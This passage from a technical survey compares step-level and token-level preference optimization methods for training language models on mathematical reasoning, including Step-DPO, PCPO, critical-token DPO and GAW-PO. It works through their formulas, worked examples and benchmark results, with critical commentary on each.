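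This method pairs each wrong solution with the right solution it branched from. The error's location is less exact, because the continuation may stay correct for several steps before going wrong. To check that the gains didn't come only from more data, Lu and colleagues also trained on a similar number of ordinary pairs. On MATH, Step-Controlled DPO beat this baseline by 2.0, 0.3 and 2.2 points for three versions of Mistral-7B.

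Branching could also help with saturated questions, which the model normally always solves, so the standard recipe has no wrong solution to use. A high enough temperature will make the model fail even on these. Lu and colleagues did not test this, since they branched only from correct solutions to problems that the model had also got wrong in ordinary sampling.

### How much of each solution to include

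These methods disagree about what to do with the text after the first error. Hwang and colleagues compared the options using DeepSeekMath-7B:

| Chosen text | Rejected text | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole solution | Whole solution | 74.8% | 34.9% |
| Next step only | Pit only | 75.7% | 35.8% |
| Rest of the solution | Pit and everything after it | 75.9% | 36.8% |
| Rest of the solution | Pit only | 78.5% | 37.7% |

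The second row resembles Step-DPO and the third resembles Step-Controlled DPO. The last row, Self-Explore's own design, did best. Hwang and colleagues had argued for this design because later steps can be logical even if they build on a mistake. In the clips example, rejecting "48 + 26 = 74" would lower the probability of a correct addition, while rewarding "48 + 24 = 72" gives the model more correct text to learn from. The comparison used one model and two datasets, but it suggests that the two sides of a pair need not cover the same amount of reasoning.

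Full-Step-DPO keeps both solutions whole and gives each step a weight based on its score. If r_i is the PRM's score for step i, the weights are

$$\alpha_i=\frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(chosen)},\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}}\ \text{(rejected)}.$$

Training therefore puts the most weight on the highest-scoring steps of the chosen solution and the lowest-scoring steps of the rejected one. Xu and colleagues set γ to 0.5, which makes the effect mild. If the three steps of the rejected solution ending in 74 score 0.95, 0.10 and 0.20, their weights are 0.25, 0.38 and 0.37. The correct first step still receives a quarter of the downward push, unless the chosen solution begins with the same words. A very large γ would put nearly all the weight on one step, much as Step-DPO does, but accuracy was best at intermediate values.

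To form pairs, the method samples 32 solutions per problem, takes the four right ones with the highest average step scores and the four wrong ones with the lowest, and makes all 16 pairings. This could keep some unsound solutions off the chosen side. But Xu and colleagues trained the PRM by copying each solution's answer label to all of its steps, so every step of an unsound solution that ends in 72 is labeled correct. The method also never pairs two right solutions, although it ranks them to select the top four.

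Full-Step-DPO beat Step-DPO on MATH for all four models, by 0.3 to 3.2 points, without GPT-4's labels. Its advantage over plain DPO is harder to interpret. In this comparison, plain DPO lowered a Qwen2 model's MATH score from 53.9% to 20.0%, whereas Lai and colleagues reached 55.0% when they trained the same model with DPO. Full-Step-DPO's weights also add up to 1 for each solution, so a long solution gets no more total weight than a short one. Plain DPO has no such correction for length, and some of the gain could come from this difference.

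### Who should write the correction

Corrected steps written by the model being trained can work better than those written by a stronger model. Lai and colleagues found that a Qwen2 model scored 55.8% on MATH when trained with its own corrections and 55.1% when trained with GPT-4's. They explain that GPT-4's wording is improbable under the model in training, which makes its probability hard to raise.

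Hwang and colleagues found something similar with Mistral-7B and a smaller set of 5,800 pairs. With completions from Mistral itself, the trained model scored 68.5% on GSM8K. With completions from DeepSeekMath, which was better at solving the problems, it scored 66.8%. With GPT-4 it scored 69.1%, but GPT-4 also identified the wrong step directly, so its advantage may come from finding errors more accurately.

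Text the model writes itself can also cause problems if it is written under unusual conditions. In *PRO-Step*, Kim, Lee and Kim (2026) train models to answer questions using a search engine. When they added solutions regenerated in response to a PRM's criticism, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference fell by 10.7 percentage points. The regenerated solutions had drifted from the model's usual pattern of searching and reasoning. So a correction seems to work best if the model could plausibly have written it unprompted, which favours sampling from the point of the error over asking for a rewrite.

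### Pairs for long chains

Single-step pairs should matter more as chains get longer, because a single error then makes up a smaller part of the rejected chain in DPO. In *Enhancing Language Model Reasoning with Structured Multi-Level Modeling*, Xiong, Payani and Fekri (2026) work with chains of up to 8,192 tokens. They marked the first error by hand in 100 wrong chains and found that its position varied widely.

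Their model produces each step in two stages. A planner, a small add-on to the language model, writes a short description of the next step, and the language model then writes the step in full. Plans and full steps get separate preference pairs. One pair might compare two plans for the same point in a solution, and another might compare two ways of carrying out the same plan. The method collects new pairs from the current model in each round, as IRPO does with whole solutions.

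To rank two candidates, Xiong and colleagues estimate the chance g that a solution continuing from each one will reach the right answer. They form a pair if

$$\log g(\text{chosen})-\log g(\text{rejected})>0.4,$$

which means that the chosen candidate is about 1.5 times as likely to succeed. This finds useful steps without a PRM or a judge, and it gives each rejected step a partner from the same point in the solution.

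The estimates use only eight rollouts. If the method just counted successes, a step with six would barely clear the threshold against a step with four, and two candidates that each succeed half the time would clear it by chance in about 49% of comparisons. Xiong and colleagues instead use twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which reweights partial solutions with a learned prediction of success and should reduce this noise. They also point out that they need only the order of the two candidates, not their exact chances of success.

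The gains are much larger than in the 2024 experiments. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 51.6% over four mathematics, science and logic benchmarks with DPO on whole solutions, 59.1% with Step-DPO, and 60.0% with GRPO on the same data budget. Step-DPO also beat whole-solution DPO when both used the planner, 66.1% to 55.3%. All three models in the study had at most 8 billion parameters and first learned to imitate long chains from DeepSeek-R1, so it is less clear how much a stronger model would gain.

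*GPO* (2025) helps to explain what a model learns from pairs like these. It considers DPO on steps ranked by their advantage A, the amount by which a step raises the expected reward. The ideal result is the same as that of a reinforcement learning objective which weights the log-probability of each step by

$$e^{A/\beta}.$$

With β at 0.1, a step that raises the chance of success from 50% to 80% gets a weight of about 20, and one that lowers it to 20% gets 0.05. If the reward comes from an answer check, the weight depends only on progress towards a right answer.

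### Right solutions with wrong steps

Most of these methods assume that a right answer implies sound reasoning. To support this assumption, Lu and colleagues read 87 right solutions from their training data and found errors in only 2 of 369 steps. If the two errors were in different solutions, 2.3% were unsound, although with a sample this small the true rate could be as high as 8%. They had also filtered out solutions containing words such as "error" or "apologies", and the check covered only school and competition mathematics. Hwang and colleagues make the same assumption for problems with many possible answers, but note that it fails for true-or-false and multiple-choice questions.

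All three methods can mishandle the earlier solution to the clips problem, in which two errors cancel and the last step is 36 + 36 = 72. Step-DPO collects only solutions with wrong answers, so it wouldn't check this one for errors. Self-Explore could use the whole solution as chosen text. Step-Controlled DPO could cut it after the false step and reward "36 + 36 = 72" over another continuation.

Jiao and colleagues instead put two right solutions in the same pair. They trained a PRM on rollouts to predict how many of K completions from a given step would succeed. Let p_t be the predicted probability that at least C of them do after step t. The score for the whole solution is the product

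$$r(y)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t,$$

and two right solutions form a pair if their scores differ by more than a set margin. The solution with cancelling errors would probably lose to the sound one, since few completions would recover from its false step. Jiao and colleagues added these correct-correct pairs to the ordinary correct-incorrect ones and trained on both with DPO. This addresses the question of which right solution is better, but it doesn't isolate the error, because each pair still contains two whole solutions.

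Adding the pairs raised a Llama 2 model from 53.1% to 55.5% on LogiQA-v2, the multiple-choice logic test, where lucky guesses are common. The results in mathematics were weaker. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model rose from 50.6% to 52.8% on GSM8K but fell from 16.0% to 15.7% on MATH, and a stronger DeepSeekMath model hardly changed on either. The pairs also added training data, which may account for part of the gains.

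They then had GPT-4 compare the reasoning on 261 logic questions that the models trained with and without the extra pairs both answered correctly. Overall, GPT-4 preferred the solution from the model trained with the extra pairs in 67.8% of cases. It found that model's reasoning more reasonable in 52.5% of cases, with the rest divided between ties and losses, and its solutions more concise in nearly 60%. Multiplying step scores penalises length, so the pairs favour short solutions as well as reliable ones, and it is hard to say how much of GPT-4's overall preference comes from each. Because the scores measure the chance of success, an unsound shortcut could still be chosen as the preferred solution.

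PRO-Step deals with that weakness by judging validity separately. Here a step can be a search query as well as a piece of reasoning, and a bad search sometimes leads to the right answer by coincidence. Kim and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter model, QwQ-32B, label steps from about 32,000 attempts, checking both the logic and the support in the retrieved documents. They trained a PRM on these labels and used it to guide a tree search, in which several candidate steps branch from the same point. Each candidate s gets the value

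$$V(s)=\bar Q(s)+\alpha\,\hat r(s),$$

where Q̄ averages the results further down the tree and r̂ is 1 if the PRM approves the step and 0 if not. Two candidates from the same point form a pair if their values differ by enough. Suppose two queries both lead to the right answer and have a Q̄ of 0.8. If α is 0.5 and the PRM approves only one of them, their values are 1.3 and 0.8, and the approved query becomes the chosen one. The pair locates the flaw in a step and can also rank two routes to the same answer. The ranking is a compromise, however, because a flawed step wins if its results are better by more than α.

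Without the PRM, the average share of exactly matching answers on five question-answering datasets fell from 34.5% to 32.7%. Judging the steps therefore helped the model find right answers, but this test doesn't measure whether those answers rest on better evidence. The labels are also imperfect. In an audit of 500 samples, QwQ-32B's agreement with Claude Opus 4.7 was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

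Kim and colleagues also used the same step data to test whether pairs were needed. Imitating only the chosen steps gave an average of 30.2%. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from separate examples labelled good or bad, gave 28.0%, and DPO gave 34.5%. KTO was the best of the three on PopQA, whose questions need a single lookup, but fell behind on questions that need several. KTO used only the correctness labels, while the DPO pairs also reflected how well each step turned out, so the results don't compare the training methods alone.

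For agents that act in a browser or another environment, the equivalent of a shared opening is a shared state, such as the same web page with the same history. Two actions taken from that state differ only in what the agent did next. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a related method called CausalFlow, which changes individual steps of a failed run to find the ones that caused the failure, then pairs each with a validated correction. Step-DPO similarly locates errors and pairs them with corrections in mathematics. But CausalFlow starts from failures, so it gives no way to choose between two runs that both succeeded.

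## The case for choosing pairs by token probabilities

Step-DPO and similar methods write new text to give each wrong solution a well-matched partner. Searching for that partner among the correct solutions the model has already written takes less compute. Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization (PCPO), which Yang and colleagues published in 2025, does this using the model's own token probabilities. IRPO and ScPO choose pairs using only final answers, and Yang and colleagues argue that token probabilities also capture a solution's internal logic. Their results are better evidence that the method works than that this explanation is correct.

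### How PCPO picks a partner

The current model writes 16 solutions to each problem, and an answer check sorts them into right and wrong. Scoring every pair takes too much computing power, so PCPO first filters the pairs by Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. For each wrong solution, it keeps only the k nearest right ones.

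The model then reads both solutions in each remaining pair and assigns every token a probability, given the problem and the text before that token. A matching function lines up, in order, the tokens that the two solutions have in common. If a shared token has probability P_w in the right solution and P_l in the wrong one, its score is

$$c_t=\exp\big(-|\log P_w-\log P_l|\big),$$

which is just the smaller probability divided by the larger. Probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4 give 0.5, and equal probabilities give 1. The score for the pair adds these up and divides by the number of tokens in the rejected solution:

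$$S(y_w,y_l)=\frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_{t}c_t.$$

Suppose the wrong solution has 100 tokens, 80 of them match tokens in the right one, and the matched tokens score 0.9 on average. Then S is 80 × 0.9 / 100, or 0.72. A pair scores high if the two texts overlap a lot and the model gives the shared tokens similar probabilities in both.

For each wrong solution, PCPO keeps the right solution with the highest score. Six wrong solutions give six pairs, in which one right solution may appear several times and another not at all. Dividing by the rejected solution's length has no effect on this choice, because all the candidates for a given wrong solution are divided by the same number. It matters only in training, where the score becomes a weight on the IRPO loss:

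$$\mathcal L_{\text{PCPO}}=S\left[-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)\big)-\alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right].$$

A pair that scores 0.8 counts twice as much as one that scores 0.4. ScPO has the same form but uses the vote margin as the weight. Yang and colleagues set α to 1 and β to 0.5. They ran two rounds, using fresh solutions from the new model in the second.

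Choosing pairs by token probabilities should probably help, though for a reason that has little to do with logic. If two solutions open with the same words, each of those tokens follows the same text in both, so its two probabilities are equal and it scores exactly 1. A long shared opening therefore raises the pair's score. That opening also cancels in the DPO gradient, so PCPO tends to choose pairs in which less irrelevant text affects the update.

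### Four solutions in two styles

Yang and colleagues illustrate the method with four solutions that Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote to one problem. Maria buys eight DVDs at $15 each in one shop, twelve at $12 in another and five online at $16.99. She gets 15% off what she bought in the two shops. The discount is 15% of $264, or $39.60, so she pays $309.35 for all the DVDs.

Solutions a and b get this right. Solutions c and d both give the discount as $45 and end at $303.95. The four also come in two styles: a and c begin with Maria and what she bought, while b and d begin with the shop. The pair scores are:

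| | Right solution a | Right solution b |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong solution c | 0.791 | 0.525 |
| Wrong solution d | 0.559 | 0.793 |

All four pairs are equally eligible under the answer label, so an answer-based recipe chooses among them at random. PCPO pairs c with a and d with b. Pairing c with b would also train the model to prefer one word order over the other, which is unrelated to the mistake.

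Even in the well-matched pairs, most of the text doesn't cancel exactly, because solutions b and d share only their first 14 words, and a and c only their first four. The best match overall can also be a worse match where the error is. Solution d is paired with b, which writes the discount rate as 0.15, although a and d both write it as 15/100.

All four solutions use the same method, and the reasoning in both correct ones is sound. PCPO separated two styles of wording here, but this example can't show whether it separates good reasoning from bad.

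### Results on four models

Yang and colleagues trained four models on 30,000 problems, drawn equally from GSM8K, MATH and two other collections. The table shows accuracy after two rounds of each method, with one answer per problem. OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad problems.

| Model and test | Before | IRPO | ScPO | PCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 81.1% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
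| Llama-3-8B, MATH-500 | 30.8% | 30.6% | 32.2% | 33.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, OlympiadBench | 8.1% | 6.7% | 7.9% | 9.5% |
| Mathstral-7B, GSM8K | 84.3% | 87.7% | 87.6% | 89.0% |
| Mathstral-7B, MATH-500 | 57.2% | 58.4% | 60.4% | 61.8% |
| Mathstral-7B, OlympiadBench | 21.8% | 24.6% | 24.1% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 76.4% | 77.6% | 76.8% | 78.0% |
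| Qwen2.5-7B, OlympiadBench | 38.5% | 40.1% | 39.9% | 40.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GSM8K | 92.9% | 92.7% | 93.1% | 93.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 81.0% | 79.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OlympiadBench | 43.4% | 44.6% | 44.6% | 44.3% |

PCPO comes first in every row except the last, but the margins are small. Each MATH-500 problem counts for 0.2 points, so PCPO leads the better of the two older methods by five problems for Llama, seven for Mathstral, and two and three for the Qwen models. With 500 problems, a score near 33% has a standard error of about two points, although testing every method on the same problems removes some of that noise.

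The fourth test, AMC23, has only 40 problems, so each problem is worth 2.5 points. PCPO beat ScPO on it by two problems for Llama and two for Mathstral, and tied with ScPO for both Qwen models. Llama scored 10% after PCPO, the same as before any training.

Yang and colleagues suggest that new pairs added less to the Qwen models because their developers had already put them through repeated fine-tuning and training with a reward model. This is plausible. If it is right, new pairs may also add less to models in 2026, which have usually had much more of this training.

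### How much comes from the pairs

PCPO changes both the pairs and the loss, so Yang and colleagues also trained Llama with plain DPO on the pairs from each method. After two rounds, PCPO's pairs gave 31.8% on MATH-500, only one problem more than ScPO's 31.6%, while IRPO's gave 30.0%. On GSM8K, PCPO's pairs gave 81.9%, ScPO's 81.3% and IRPO's 81.7%. The clearest gain was on OlympiadBench, where PCPO's pairs gave 9.3%, compared with 7.0% for ScPO's and 7.4% for IRPO's.

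A further set of runs makes it possible to separate the choice of pairs from the weight S, since one of them used PCPO's pairs with the unweighted IRPO loss. These figures are for Llama after one round:

| Pairs and loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | MATH-500, vote of eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRPO pairs, IRPO loss | 79.1% | 29.4% | 35.6% |
| PCPO pairs, IRPO loss | 80.0% | 30.6% | 37.4% |
| PCPO pairs, weighted loss | 80.1% | 32.2% | 36.6% |

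On GSM8K, nearly all the gain comes from the pairs. On MATH-500, more of it comes from the weight with one answer, but the weight makes the result slightly worse with a majority vote over eight answers, so its contribution is hard to determine.

The evidence for the pairs themselves is more consistent. Yang and colleagues tried them with five loss functions on the four tests, again with Llama after one round. PCPO's pairs scored higher in 17 of the 20 comparisons, tied in two and scored lower in one. These results are far from independent, because the same model answered the same test problems each time. But many small gains in the same direction are more convincing than any one of them.

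The extra compute time is modest. One round of PCPO takes 8.9 hours on eight A800 GPUs, compared with 7.7 hours for a round of IRPO or ScPO. Scoring pairs accounts for the 1.2-hour difference.

### Likeness and soundness

PCPO's score measures how alike two solutions are. It can't measure how coherent either one is, because the same solution scores differently in different pairs. Solution a, for example, scores 0.791 when paired with c and 0.559 when paired with d. The token score is also symmetric, so swapping the right and wrong solutions doesn't change it.

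Yang and colleagues reason that a high token score suggests the preceding text is the most relevant context for predicting the token. This doesn't follow from the formula. A token with probability 0.01 in both solutions scores 1, although neither context makes it likely. A token with probabilities 0.9 and 0.45 scores 0.5, although both contexts make it fairly likely.

Choosing by likeness can even favour bad reasoning. Suppose the model has written these three solutions to the clips problem:

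| Solution | Text | Numbers that differ from the wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Half of 48 is 36. 48 + 36 = 84" | |
| Right and sound | "Half of 48 is 24. 48 + 24 = 72" | 3 |
| Right but unsound | "Half of 48 is 36. 36 + 36 = 72" | 2 |

The unsound solution is closer to the wrong one by edit distance. The two also share a longer opening, which includes the false claim that half of 48 is 36, so PCPO would probably choose the unsound solution. The false claim would then cancel out of the DPO update, and training would reward "36 + 36 = 72".

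PCPO would choose unsound chains that reach the right answer more often than random pairing does if those chains make the same mistakes as the wrong solutions. It would choose them less often if most wrong solutions are sound until a late mistake. The experiments scored final answers, so they can't show which case is more common.

The token probabilities also may not be needed. The edit-distance filter already favours similar texts, and the nearest right solution may often also have the highest score. No baseline uses edit distance alone, so the gains could come mostly from pairing similar texts. A simple experiment could test this by pairing each wrong solution with its nearest right one, keeping the loss the same, and measuring how much accuracy drops. Choosing pairs this way would also avoid computing probabilities for the selection step.

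Researchers also disagree about whether similar solutions make the best pairs. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) instead recommends the pairs with the largest gap in reasoning quality, though a pair could meet both criteria. Razin and colleagues found that DPO is most likely to lower the probability of the chosen solution when it is similar to the rejected one. PCPO keeps IRPO's likelihood term, which should help prevent this. On the same pairs, the PCPO loss raised the probability of the chosen solutions more clearly than plain DPO did.

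Unlike answer labels, PCPO therefore gives a reason to choose one right solution over another when pairing it with a wrong one. But it never compares two right solutions directly, and it can't use saturated questions.

### Choosing pairs and weighting tokens

Other methods use token probabilities after someone has already chosen the pair. A more general form of the DPO loss makes the difference clear:

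$$-\sum_{(y_w,y_l)\in P} v\,\log\sigma\Big(\beta\sum_t a_t\log\rho(y_{w,t})-\beta\sum_t b_t\log\rho(y_{l,t})\Big).$$

Here P is the set of pairs, and ρ for a single token is its probability under the model being trained divided by its probability under the reference model. Plain DPO sets v and every a_t and b_t to 1. PCPO chooses P and sets v for each pair. It computes its score from individual tokens, but its loss weights all the tokens in a solution equally. Token-weighting methods take P as given and change a_t or b_t, so that some tokens count more than others.

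Pair selection and token weighting solve different parts of the problem, and in principle they can work together. A well-chosen partner lets a correct step in the rejected solution largely cancel. Token weights can protect that step regardless of the partner by giving it a small b_t.

### Finding the critical token

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Critical Tokens Matter*, looked for single tokens after which a solution almost always fails. They took wrong solutions from Llama-3-8B and sampled 64 completions after every token. The critical token is the first one after which none of the 64 completions is right and the success rate stays below 5% for all later tokens. It is much like the "first pit" in Self-Explore, but is a token rather than a step. They found a critical token in all 100 MATH solutions they examined and in 99 of the 100 from GSM8K.

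In one example, the critical token was "owed". Every completion after it failed, while replacing it with "paid" made success much more likely. When Lin and colleagues made the model choose a different token at the critical position, it reached the right answer about 30% of the time and solved over 90% of the problems at least once in 64 attempts. The definition guarantees some recovery, because the text before the critical token must have led to at least one right answer, but 30% is a strong effect for changing one token.

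In 65% of the GSM8K solutions and 87% of the MATH solutions, the critical token was not the token that human annotators marked as the error. Of the 100 critical tokens on MATH, 56 came before the marked error and 31 came after it. A model can commit to an approach that will fail before it writes anything false, and it can sometimes recover from a false statement. Critical tokens therefore share a weakness with other rollout labels, which track whether a solution reaches the right answer rather than whether its reasoning is valid.

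Sampling after every token is far too expensive for training data. On GSM8K it takes about 581,000 generated tokens for each wrong solution, and on MATH about 7.6 million. Lin and colleagues therefore use a shortcut called contrastive estimation. They fine-tune one copy of the model on right solutions and another on wrong ones, and compare the probabilities P⁺ and P⁻ that the two copies give to each token of a rejected solution:

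$$\log s_t=(1+\lambda)\log P^+_t-\lambda\log P^-_t-\log Z.$$

Z normalises the scores and λ is 1, so s_t is proportional to (P⁺)²/P⁻. Suppose only "owed" and "paid" are possible at some position. The copy trained on right solutions gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, and the copy trained on wrong solutions gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Before normalisation, "owed" scores 0.04/0.6 ≈ 0.07 and "paid" scores 0.64/0.4 = 1.6. After normalisation, the scores are about 0.04 and 0.96.

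Their training method, critical-token DPO (cDPO), gives each token of the rejected solution the weight b_t = 1 − s_t and leaves the weights in the chosen solution unchanged. In this example, the push to lower a token's probability would be 0.96 of its usual strength for "owed" and 0.04 for "paid". Lin and colleagues estimate that their method uses 0.002% of the compute that rollouts need. They count a training pass over a whole solution as equal to generating one token, so the real saving is smaller, though still very large.

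They tested cDPO on Llama-3 8B and 70B and on DeepSeekMath-7B. The table gives averages over the three models:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 67.0% | 30.1% |
| Imitating right solutions | 70.1% | 30.9% |
| DPO, better of two versions | 71.3% | 30.5% |
| Token-level DPO | 71.7% | 30.8% |
| DPO with IRPO's likelihood term | 75.4% | 32.3% |
| cDPO | 77.2% | 33.4% |

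IRPO's likelihood term accounts for most of cDPO's improvement over plain DPO. cDPO adds another 1.8 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on MATH-500, though its MATH-500 lead with DeepSeekMath was only one problem. During training on GSM8K, cDPO made the chosen solutions more likely and the rejected ones much less likely, whereas plain DPO made both less likely.

Part of that difference may come from the training settings. The token weights weaken the push against rejected text, so Lin and colleagues doubled the learning rate for cDPO. But the chosen text has no such weights, so the higher rate also strengthened the push toward correct solutions. A baseline with the same imbalance but no token weights would show how much the critical tokens contribute.

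cDPO can't tell sound right solutions from unsound ones. Its "right" model learns from solutions that passed an answer check, including any with faulty reasoning, and its weights apply only to the rejected side. Its use of probability ratios resembles the step scores that Yuan and colleagues obtained from answer labels, and it has the same dependence on those labels.

### Token-level DPO

Despite its name, token-level DPO (TDPO) doesn't decide which tokens matter most. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization*, wanted to control how far the model drifts from the reference model at each position. DPO's derivation has one normalising constant per problem, which cancels between the two solutions. If the derivation works token by token, there is a constant at every position that depends on the text so far, and these don't cancel. Zeng and colleagues show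 that what remains is a difference between two measures of drift. For one solution, the drift is

$$D(y)=\sum_t\sum_z \pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(z\mid x,y_{<t})},$$

where z runs over every token that could come next. This is the forward KL divergence, summed over positions. It grows quickly when the model abandons something that the reference model considered likely. If the reference model gives two options 50% each and training moves them to 90% and 10%, the drift at that position is 0.51. At 99% and 1% it is 1.61.

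The loss then becomes

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\rho(y_w)-\beta\log\rho(y_l)-\alpha\beta\,[D(y_l)-D(y_w)]\Big).$$

In the better of Zeng and colleagues' two versions, α is 0.5 and the model gets no gradient from D(y_w). The extra term therefore discourages drift only along the rejected solution, where they had found that models trained with DPO drift fastest.

The tests covered film reviews and chat, with no separate test of mathematics. The chat result was good for a chatbot because agreement and variety improved together. Pythia-2.8B, trained on conversations that people had rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, scored 67.3% on a measure of agreement with the preferred replies, compared with 59.4% under DPO. The entropy of its replies, a measure of their variety, rose from 3.2 to 4.9.

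The benefit hardly carries over to mathematics. Lin and colleagues found that TDPO beat DPO by only 0.4 and 0.3 points on average. Yang and colleagues measured 79.8% for both methods on GSM8K, and 29.8% against 29.4% on MATH-500, a difference of two problems. Even on chat benchmarks, *TGDPO* (2025) found the two methods very close, and noted that TDPO has no token-level reward to guide it.

Yang and colleagues also trained TDPO on PCPO's pairs, one of the few tests that combine a method of choosing pairs with a token-level loss. Accuracy went from 79.8% to 79.7% on GSM8K and from 29.8% to 30.4% on MATH-500. The two methods don't interfere with each other, but combining them adds little. Since TDPO doesn't weight tokens by importance, we don't yet know whether cDPO's weights would add to the gains from PCPO's pairs.

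### Newer ways to treat tokens separately

More recent methods avoid the two extra models that cDPO needs. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) have the model judge the two responses against each other and take the token weights from its attention. This needs only two extra passes per pair and improved results on three chat benchmarks.

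Oi, Ukai and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization*, change the shape of the loss. DPO adds up all the tokens and then applies the logistic function once. Their version applies it at every position i and adds up the results:

$$-\sum_i\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\rho(y_{w,i})-\beta\log\rho(y_{l,i})\big).$$

The loss then makes a smaller update at positions where the model already separates the two solutions, regardless of the other positions. But it compares tokens by position, such as the tenth token of one solution with the tenth of the other, and these may be unrelated once the texts diverge. It should therefore probably work best on closely matched pairs, such as those PCPO picks. Oi and colleagues also allow units longer than a token, which would make the comparison less sensitive to small shifts in wording.

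The method closest to the original credit assignment problem is from October 2026. Dutulescu, Ruseti and colleagues (2026), in *GAW-PO*, ask whether pushing down a rejected token would also damage the chosen solution. They compute the gradient g_t of each rejected token's log-probability and take its dot product with two others: the gradient g⁺ of the chosen solution in the same pair, and the average ḡ⁺ over all chosen solutions in the dataset. The larger product is the token's alignment, which sets its weight:

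$$A_t=\max\big(g_t\cdot g^+,\;g_t\cdot\bar g^+\big),\qquad b_t=\sigma\!\left(-\frac{A_t}{\max_{t'}|A_{t'}|}\right).$$

If a wrong solution to the clips problem halves 48 correctly and then stops, the halving step should align with the right solution and get a low weight, while the early stop should get a higher one. Because gradients depend on context, steps can align even when the two solutions use different words. An earlier method, AAO, compares tokens by context-free embeddings. Dutulescu and colleagues give an example where it would protect a wrong "2" because a 2 appears elsewhere in the chosen response.

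The formula keeps the weights between σ(−1) = 0.27 and σ(1) = 0.73. The most harmful token therefore gets at most 2.7 times the weight of the most useful one, and the push against rejected text is weaker overall than in DPO. Giving every rejected token a weight of one half would weaken the push by a similar amount, which makes it the fairest baseline for judging whether the choice of tokens matters.

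Dutulescu and colleagues used their method to train a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 209,000 pairs. Its average score on 11 benchmarks of mathematics, reasoning, coding and question answering was 0.97 points higher than with DPO and 0.65 points higher than with the best competing method. When they lowered β, which lets the model move further from the reference, DPO became much worse, while their method kept improving. The pairs came from general instruction data, so the experiment doesn't directly test correct-incorrect pairs.

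The GAW-PO formula does not require the rejected solution to be wrong, so it could also be applied to a pair of correct solutions. There it might spare the steps that both solutions need and concentrate on the ones that make one of them worse. But the formula takes the labels "chosen" and "rejected" as given, so using it this way would first require another way to decide which correct solution is better.

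## The case for ranking same-answer solutions by quality

Some researchers rank correct solutions by the quality of their reasoning, and treat a correct answer as only one sign of quality. They argue that a model learns from the gap in quality between the two solutions in a pair. If so, two solutions that both end in 72 can make a useful pair if one has better reasoning.

### Learning from two weak answers

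The argument grew out of work on general chat models. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed that a model can improve by learning to prefer the better of two responses, even if neither is better than what it already writes. Imitating the better response in such a pair would do nothing or make the model worse. They call the difference in quality between the two responses the delta.

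The first test used the number of sections with bold headings as an easily counted stand-in for quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct averaged 5.9 sections per response before training, and every training response had two or three.

| Training | Sections per response afterwards |
|---|---|
| Imitating responses with three sections | 4.4 |
| DPO, three sections preferred to two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two sections preferred to three | 1.1 |
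| DPO, three sections preferred to three | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate responses with three headings lowered its heading count because it already wrote more than three. Training it with DPO to prefer three headings over two raised the count to 81, with nearly every word turned into a heading. As delta learning predicts, DPO extended the difference between chosen and rejected responses far beyond the examples. The same could happen with any other consistent difference between chosen and rejected solutions, such as their length.

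In a more realistic test, Geng and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Tülu-3-8B-SFT, to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to those from one half its size, without checking any answers or using a judge. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, and accuracy on MATH rose from 31.2% to 42.6%. The original Tülu 3 preference data gave an average of 63.0 and the same MATH accuracy, although it drew on much larger models and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. GPT-4o judged the larger model's response better in 80.5% of pairs, so the method seems to tolerate a fair number of pairs in which the preferred response is the worse one.

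A simple model helps to explain this. Suppose a classifier is a vector θ, the perfect classifier is a vector θ* of length 1, and α is the cosine of the angle between them, which rises with accuracy. A student learns to prefer the labels of teacher c to those of teacher r. On average, training moves the student in the direction

$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\|\theta_c\|}-\frac{\theta_r}{\|\theta_r\|},\qquad v\cdot\theta^*=\alpha_c-\alpha_r.$$

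The second expression is positive whenever teacher c is more accurate, however poor both teachers are. The rest of v is error, which does the most harm when it aligns with the student's own errors, but this rarely happens when the vectors have many dimensions. In an example from Geng and colleagues, the student is right 80% of the time and the teachers 70% and 60%. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs improve the student.

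Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen models, and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the average gap between chosen and rejected ratings grew to about 0.55, then levelled off. Two datasets made the trained model worse. Both paired chosen responses from the 72-billion-parameter model with rejected ones from one of the next two sizes down. The chosen and rejected responses were all much better than the trained model's own, and DPO made both less likely.

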